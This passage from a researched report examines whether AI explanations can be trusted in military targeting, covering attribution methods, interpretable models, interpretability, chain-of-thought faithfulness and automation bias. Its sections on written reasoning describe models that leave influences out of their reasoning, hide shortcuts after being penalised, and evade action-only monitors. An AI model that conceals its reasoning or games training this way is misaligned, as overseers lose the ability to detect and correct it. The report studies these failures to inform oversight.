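Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time within a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

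Even given the theorem, 0.55 is still a correct answer to how credit should be shared out. The theorem also leaves room for exceptions, such as linear models, where attributions are dependable, and sufficiently small changes, whose effect a plain gradient shows correctly. For other questions about changes, the researchers recommend making the change and running the model again. In the two-evidence example, this takes one more run, without the database entry, and gives 0.30. An input with thousands of pixels and many combinations to try would need many more runs, so the analyst has to choose a specific question.

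### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the level of detail. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

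Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the example of the database entry, 0.55 and 0.60 are both correct. But users need to know what each method measures, and many seem not to. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86 per cent of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no idea. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree about them. Users would then have fewer conflicts to resolve, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

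Retraining a model can also change an explanation, even when the explanation method stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable (unchanged by retraining) and complete (placing every feature above or below every other) all at once.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that radio traffic and vehicle movements rise and fall together around headquarters. Training from two random starting points produces two equally accurate models, one that relies more on radio traffic and one that relies more on vehicle movements. A ranking that is faithful to both models must put a different feature first for each, so it can't be stable. It can avoid this conflict only by declaring the features tied, which gives up completeness. The researchers checked the theorem in Lean, a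 program that verifies proofs, and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

Retraining a model can reverse an explanation's ranking of the evidence, which affects reviewers more than operators. An operator uses one model, and a ranking can be faithful to that model whatever a retrained version would do. But a reviewer might approve a system partly because explanations showed that it relied on sensible evidence, and a routine update could then reverse the ranking without affecting accuracy. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions from at least 25 separately trained models, which brought reversals below 1 per cent in their tests. The average shows which evidence such models tend to use, but an army fields only one of them, and that one may differ from the average.

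### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest one, that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000.

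Suppose a building must score at least 0.50 to appear on the target list. The counterfactual explanation for the walled building would be that it is on the list because of the database entry, without which it would have scored 0.30 and dropped off. Without the movement data, it would still have scored 0.60 and stayed on the list. An analyst can see from this what would have to be different for the building to leave the list, and so which evidence to check first.

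Counterfactuals have an advantage in faithfulness because the software can confirm each one by running the model on the changed input. A confirmed counterfactual is true of the model, even if it covers only one alternative, but it may not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a person who holds a belief for a good or bad reason, such as someone who considers a person trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The counterfactual would correctly identify the star sign as the reason for that belief.

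Choosing which change to show in a counterfactual is difficult. For an image, the smallest change that alters a network's output is often a faint pattern that no person can see, which would tell the analyst nothing. Designers have to restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing the wall or the trucks, and any cue they leave out will never appear in an explanation. Rudin objects that the "minimal" change can differ from person to person, and that counterfactuals do not help users combine a score with information the model never received. For example, if the model has no input for patrol reports, no counterfactual can show how far the patrol's sighting of children arriving at the building should lower the 0.9 score.

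### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In her view, any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which ones are wrong.

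An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. For example, models that predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal record, which correlate with race in American data. An explanation based on race could therefore match such a model's predictions fairly well, even if the model never used race.

The argument is strongest against explanations meant to represent the whole model. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which can be accurate about one case without imitating the model everywhere else. But it's a good reason not to accept a fluent summary of a targeting system as an account of what the system does.

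The main evidence for readable models comes from criminal justice. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that considers more than 130 factors, to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

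A readable scoring model for targets might add three points for two independent sources, add two for military radio traffic, and subtract four for a database entry more than a year old. Anyone could see how a building got its score, whether the rules were sensible and what they left out. The analyst would know at once that the patrol's report of children had not counted. The explanation would be faithful because it would be the model itself.

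Critics reply that some tasks need opaque models. Courtroom data consist of variables that are already meaningful, such as age or past arrests, but a satellite image is a grid of brightness values, and nobody has written a short list of rules that reliably finds a camouflaged vehicle in one. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images and that readability is harder to define there, but maintains that designers can build in some readability without losing accuracy. Wood expects military use to favour more sophisticated and less transparent systems, because armed forces usually act on incomplete information. Many older weapons don't raise this problem. Anti-radiation missiles, for instance, home in on a radar's radio signature and generally use no AI.

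The two sides are partly talking about different stages of the work. An opaque network may be the only practical way to find vehicles and buildings in imagery, but ranking the results uses evidence that people can name, and simple models have done well on that kind of data. A state could recognise objects with an opaque network and rank targets with readable rules. The analyst would still have to trust the network's detection of three trucks in the courtyard, but could see exactly how the trucks affected the ranking. Nobody has shown publicly that a readable ranking would match the opaque ones now in use. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate a readable alternative would be, and a military reviewer could ask a manufacturer for the same comparison.

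Readable rules are a risk in war, because an enemy who obtained them would know how to stay off the target list. Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed. That argument is more persuasive for credit scores, which people can improve by managing their money well, than for targeting, where an enemy could disguise a headquarters as a school.

### Looking inside the network

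Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do and how they combine to produce its behaviour. For the walled building, they would try to identify which internal concepts led from the pixels to the 0.9, and whether "perimeter wall" was one of them. This work is too slow for an analyst during an operation, but it could help a reviewer who has months.

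Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual activations are usually hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. They look at the inputs that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "wall" or "vehicle". They can then trace how features in one layer affect those in the next, in chains called circuits.

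A plausible label may be wrong, so researchers test it by intervening in the network. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the main tests: ablation switches a feature off, patching copies in activations from a run on a different input, and steering makes a feature stronger or weaker. If switching off "wall" cut the building's score from 0.9 to 0.3 while switching off "vehicle" hardly changed it, a reviewer would have causal evidence about what the network relies on.

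*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveys progress in understanding models' internal workings. In 2014, researchers visualised an image network and found that its early layers detected edges and its later layers more complex patterns. By 2020, others were describing circuits, and by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. The survey argues for continuing this work because behavioural tests can miss serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being trained or tested. But it says it's unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch those failures.

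The survey lists known faults in sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and single concepts that split into several features. The features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, so two teams could study the same targeting model and produce different lists of its concepts. The textbook adds that people may label features according to what they expect to find, and that switching features on and off may put a network into states it would never reach in use.

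Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found errors in attribution graphs, a standard way of drawing a model's circuits. The experiments used small public language models. The autoencoder for one of them picks 16 of 32,768 features at each position in a text. An attribution graph predicts how changing a feature will affect the next layer. This prediction relies on the same features staying active there. When Li switched off one feature, the selection of active features in the next layer changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of layers. For one pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1.

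Li's corrected diagram, which recalculates the selection, reduced that error to 0.121. But it was worse than the original diagram at predicting how the model's output would change in a test of subject-verb agreement. This was one task on one small model, and larger systems may differ, but it shows that researchers can't assume a more accurate diagram of the features will better explain the output. Li also found that rerunning the model gave exact answers and was faster than using the corrected diagram for the numbers of changes timed.

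*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concludes that mechanistic interpretability cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. The paper contrasts it with nuclear verification under a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and trained experts from either side could check the measurement against an agreed standard.

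The two researchers support their judgement with a review from 2024, which is old for this field, but the work from November 2026 supports the same judgement. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a network's internals because the field has not agreed on one. They also cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can test and reproduce. Nuclear inspectors agreed on an instrument and how to interpret its readings, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature.

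The judgement is less convincing for narrow claims. Suppose a team reports that suppressing a pattern of activations it labels "wall" lowers the building's score from 0.9 to 0.3. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test and should get the same number, even if they dispute the label. Experts could accept that result today, but not, on present evidence, a claim that the network has no other way of producing a high score or that it contains no hidden behaviour. That would require a nearly complete account of the network, and nobody has produced one for a model large enough to be useful in targeting.

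## Can a language model's written reasoning be taken as its reasons?

A language model can write an explanation of its own output, whereas engineers have to add one to an image network's score afterwards. An officer who asks a language model why it ranked a building fourth will get an answer in good English within seconds. Armed forces now build these models into targeting and planning software. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US commanders could use Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance.

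A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. Nothing in this process checks what the model writes about its own workings against those workings, so a fluent account of why it ranked the building fourth may be right, partly right or invented.

### Three kinds of text on the officer's screen

Suppose a language model reads the whole file on the walled building: the movement data, the nine-year-old database entry, two intercepted messages and the patrol's report. It recommends the building as a probable headquarters. The officer may then see a chain of thought, a justification or a set of citations.

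A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Because this text comes first, it can affect the answer, and on a hard problem the model may need it, much as a person needs paper for long division. But the answer can also depend on things the model never writes down.

A model writes a justification after it has given its recommendation, usually because someone asked for one, so the justification can't have contributed to the recommendation. The model writes a paragraph that fits the recommendation and the file. If the old database entry had determined the recommendation, the model could still write a persuasive paragraph about the intercepted messages.

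Citations point to documents in the file and are the easiest of the three to check independently. Without access to the model, the officer can look up the intercepted message and see whether it exists, whether the model reports it accurately, and how old it is. This check reveals little about how the model produced the ranking, because a real and accurately reported message may have had no effect on it. To test whether the message had an effect, someone has to remove it and run the model again.

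If the justification contains specific facts, the officer can check them in the same way. A phrase like "activity consistent with a command post" gives the officer nothing to look up. The officer also can't tell from reading the justification whether the facts in it produced the recommendation.

Researchers can test a chain of thought by altering it and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. How much the answers depended on the written text varied widely between tasks.

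An operator may not see the chain of thought at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded what the main vendors showed their customers in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of the hidden words. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary written by a model, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. Google displayed the model's thinking in a console beside the response. Armed forces may negotiate other terms. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) acknowledges that developers have grounds for caution, because competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information. But a summary is also generated text, and it may leave out the information the officer needs most.

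### Planting a hint and looking for it

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they test its written reasoning by giving it a reason they know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

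Young ran this experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions covered 57 academic subjects and graduate-level science. The six kinds of hint included an answer suggested by the user, an answer hidden in metadata and information that someone had obtained unethically. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. A pattern-matching program and a panel of three language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

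The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did, so a buyer can't assume that a larger model will give a fuller account. Models acknowledged 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, compared with 53.9 per cent of those presented as the user's opinion.

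The user's opinion is the hint most likely to appear in a headquarters. A colonel might type, "I'm fairly sure this is their command post. Assess." If the model agrees because of that remark but gives four other reasons, the staff may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

Young also searched the text for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An officer who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of them. These figures are rough, because a model may mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. The classification is also uncertain, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints from the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The ranking of models is probably more dependable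 than any single percentage.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, cited by Young, the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If the same pattern held for target files, an officer would rarely learn which sound piece of evidence had determined the model's recommendation.

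Unfaithful reasoning also appears without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and defend it with a different argument each time. An officer might ask whether the walled building is more likely than the school next door to be the headquarters, then ask in a fresh session whether the school is more likely. If the model answers yes both times and argues well for each answer, it is fitting its arguments to its answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in that research, but not entirely faithful.

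### What written reasoning is still good for

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that readers will miss some misbehaviour, but still recommend investing in the method alongside others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because a chain of thought could misstate half the steps and still reveal that the model was about to do something forbidden.

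There is good evidence that written reasoning meets this lower standard. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's chain of thought outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer chains were typically more informative. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents involved in a 2026 hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face, had it been running at the time.

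An officer's question about the building is harder to answer than a monitor's question about misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process (which steps a model took) from questions about influence (why it gave the answer). The officer might ask about process, such as whether the model compared the two intercepted messages. If the comparison is long, the model may be unable to do it without writing, in which case it will appear in the text. But if the officer asks whether the colonel's remark changed the answer, the text may not show it, because the remark can influence the model without the model writing anything extra.

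So a mention in the text is much better evidence than silence. Suppose that a model's reasoning mentions an outdated database entry in 60 per cent of the cases where the model relied on it and, in passing, in 5 per cent of the cases where it did not. The officer starts by thinking the two equally likely. If the entry is mentioned, the probability that the model relied on it becomes

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.05} \approx 0.92$$

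If it is not mentioned, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

An officer who finds the entry in the model's written reasoning can be almost certain that the model relied on it, but if the entry is absent, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that the model used it.

### Less of the reasoning reaches the page

These odds are probably getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated when it warned of the problem in May.

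One of these properties is the model's need to write out its reasoning at all. AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and results in mathematics may not carry over to intelligence analysis. But weighing five items in a target file may well take a person less than 40 minutes, so a model of this kind might be able to do it without writing anything down.

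AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, and its report has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones did when the monitor had access only to their actions.

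In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that they got worse at it with more training after the initial stage. Its later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase this control. The March finding was based partly on two families of downloadable models, which may explain some of the difference.

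The same November study connects unwritten reasoning with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure success at this stage by perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. Models with lower perplexity were better able to reason without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture had a similar effect. Draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. If that is right, an army that replaces last year's model with a better one may lose some of its ability to monitor the system, even if nobody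 tried to make the model opaque.

Developers acknowledge the decline. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and they note similar concerns from Anthropic. Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging than that of past models, while maintaining that its reasoning remained legible and informative. Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to disclose:

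1. whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
2. how easily a person can read the reasoning
3. how faithful it is
4. how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
5. how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than without it

They found that no leading developer had reported all five by October 2026, although each had been reported by at least one. Most of the published results come from developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

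### Why penalising bad reasoning can backfire

A defence ministry might respond by telling its supplier to train out undesirable reasoning, but this is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means scoring well in training without doing the task properly.

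Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts increased by 26 per cent, according to the passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

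Suppose the ministry specifies that the model must never rely on database entries more than five years old, and the supplier penalises any reasoning that mentions one in training. The model may stop mentioning old entries but still rely on them. The officer would then have been better off with the original model, whose reasoning sometimes revealed the problem. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the supplier trained the model as well as what its reasoning looks like now.

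Training can also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its answer. The method does not require training against a monitor, so it avoids the pressure that spoiled Google's run. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, and in undamaged models it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It may do less for the colonel's problem, because four tidy reasons for calling the building a command post would let a reader predict the answer perfectly even if they left out the remark that produced it.

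### A commander with no other view into the model

A commander who has only the model's text should use it as a list of things to check. If the text cites an intercepted message or the database entry, someone can read the message or look up the entry's date. What they find will support or weaken the case for a strike, regardless of what went on in the model. An omission from the text proves much less. If the text never mentions the patrol's report of children at the gate, the model may not have used the report, or it may have used it without mentioning it.

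If the staff have a few minutes and the software allows it, they can also rerun the model without the colonel's remark, without the database entry, or with the question reversed. They should run each version several times, because the answers may vary. If the recommendation disappears when the colonel's remark is removed, it was not independent support for the colonel's view. If there are only twenty seconds, none of this is possible, and the written reasoning should add almost nothing to the commander's confidence.

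National reviewers can do much more before the system enters service. They could take several hundred old target files for which the truth is now known, plant an outdated entry or a superior's opinion in each, and count how often the model changes its answer and how often it gives the planted item as a reason in its written reasoning. They would need their own figures, because Young used exam questions, AISI used mathematics problems and Google's numbers came from a training run. They would also need the raw chain of thought and should require the system to log it, because an investigator with only a summary can't tell what it left out.

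Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that avoids part of the problem. A language model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. For the building, the model might write out the facts and readable ranking rules of the kind Rudin recommends. But the model would still have chosen the facts, which might include the nine-year-old entry. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can put into symbols, which probably includes much of what an analyst does with an ambiguous message.

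## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation helps an analyst only if it leads to better decisions. It should make the analyst more likely to reject the 0.9 if the walled building is really a school, but not if it is a headquarters. Researchers test this by giving people a task, an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and different kinds of explanation. They look mainly for automation bias, which shows up as over-reliance on wrong advice.

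The US military helped to start this research. Its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and Wood credits DARPA with much of the field's visibility. The field's aims include accurate models that people can understand, and users who can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them. A user who simply trusts every output more has not met the aim of appropriate trust.

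In their 2021 review of the programme, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting the explanations could cancel the benefit.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

Many early studies seemed to show that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people defer to it more often will raise their score, even an explanation with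 no useful content.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of phrases highlighted by either LIME or a human expert. For the reasoning questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by a person.

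The AI's advice made people more accurate, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted phrases. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other two tasks either, and the expert's highlights did no better than LIME's.

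These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, showing people an argument for the AI's answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. An analyst with a similar display might approve more strikes both on real headquarters and on schools misidentified as headquarters.

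Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task for themselves and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, and those who judged book reviews were the most likely to say they had ignored the AI.

The researchers also tested explanations that argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. An analyst who doubts the AI still has to identify the building. Participants did like some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the expert's explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Praise from officers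 in a survey is therefore poor evidence that a system's explanations help them catch errors.

### Making people think before they accept

People might use explanations better if something made them stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements by their flavour and carbohydrate content.

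Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing, which required them to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows the share of answers that named the right ingredient.

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
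| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient in about half of cases working alone, but in only about one in twelve with its advice and explanation on the screen. The three forcing designs recovered some of the loss, but people still did much worse on these questions than without the AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

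The two kinds of display have almost the same average accuracy. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it presumably led to a few more mistakes when the AI was right. An army might accept that trade-off, because missing a headquarters for a day is usually less serious than bombing a school. A reviewer who saw only the average accuracy would miss this trade-off.

Every group that received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop from 49 to 8 per cent came from the explanation and how much from the advice. But explanations of this kind didn't prevent the drop. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted their design more, or liked it more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Operators asked to choose their own software might well choose a version that makes them less likely to catch its errors.

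### An explanation has to be cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. People can accept an AI's advice, check it or do the task themselves. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they have little reason to check it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, for instance, looking over the AI's list of ingredients was not much easier than looking at the meal.

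They tested this idea on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its path through the maze as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

The highlighted line reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across. It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares across, which people could solve more easily alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help in mazes of any size, because they were hard work to follow. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, although a group that small gives only a rough indication. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct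 answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The same reasoning applies to an analyst with a queue of recommendations. If there are more recommendations than the analyst has time to check, the expected number of errors caught is

$$\text{errors caught} = \frac{T}{c} \times p \times d$$

where *T* is the time available, *c* is the time each check takes, *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *d* is the share of errors that a check exposes.

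Suppose the analyst has ten minutes for twenty recommendations, two of which are wrong. Redoing a judgement from the original images takes five minutes and always exposes any error. The analyst can redo two of the twenty and will catch 0.2 errors on average. If checking an explanation takes 30 seconds and exposes six errors in ten, the analyst can check all twenty and will catch 1.2 on average. But if checking an explanation also takes five minutes, the analyst will catch only 0.12 on average and would do better to ignore the explanations. Checking explanations can miss some errors and still help, provided it takes much less time than redoing the judgements.

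The maze experiments show that a good explanation can help people catch mistakes, but few real explanations are that good. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a line through a wall, which proves that the exit is wrong. A heatmap of the walled building can't show whether the score is wrong, because schools and barracks both have walls. Even if it faithfully shows that the wall produced the 0.9, the analyst still has to find out what the building is. A note that the score depends on a nine-year-old database entry is closer to the line through the wall, because the analyst can see the problem in seconds.

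Length and fluency can make an explanation less useful. The written directions described the same path as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. A language model's three-paragraph justification may take similar effort to check if the analyst has to reread the whole file.

### What hundreds of experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.5 means half a standard deviation.

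People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. On tasks that required a choice between fixed options, this shortfall was 0.27. Neither showing the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

People's own skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging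 when to trust the AI. If so, an analyst who can recognise a barracks without help should catch more of the AI's mistakes than a novice who is given a heatmap.

A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone.

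That finding doesn't contradict the experiments on over-reliance. The gain over people working alone combines cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, and it was largest where the AI outperformed the people. An explanation would increase that gain even if it only persuaded people to accept more suggestions from an AI that was usually right. The link is also only a correlation, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other respects, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. An armed force also needs to know how often its officers reject the system's wrong recommendations, which a figure for overall improvement doesn't show.

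### Evidence from military tasks

Experiments on military tasks are much rarer, and the largest did not test explanations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told participants whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, but the adviser gave no reasons.

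How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least background changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who have learned a little about a subject. The figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to follow advice, not the rate of mistakes.

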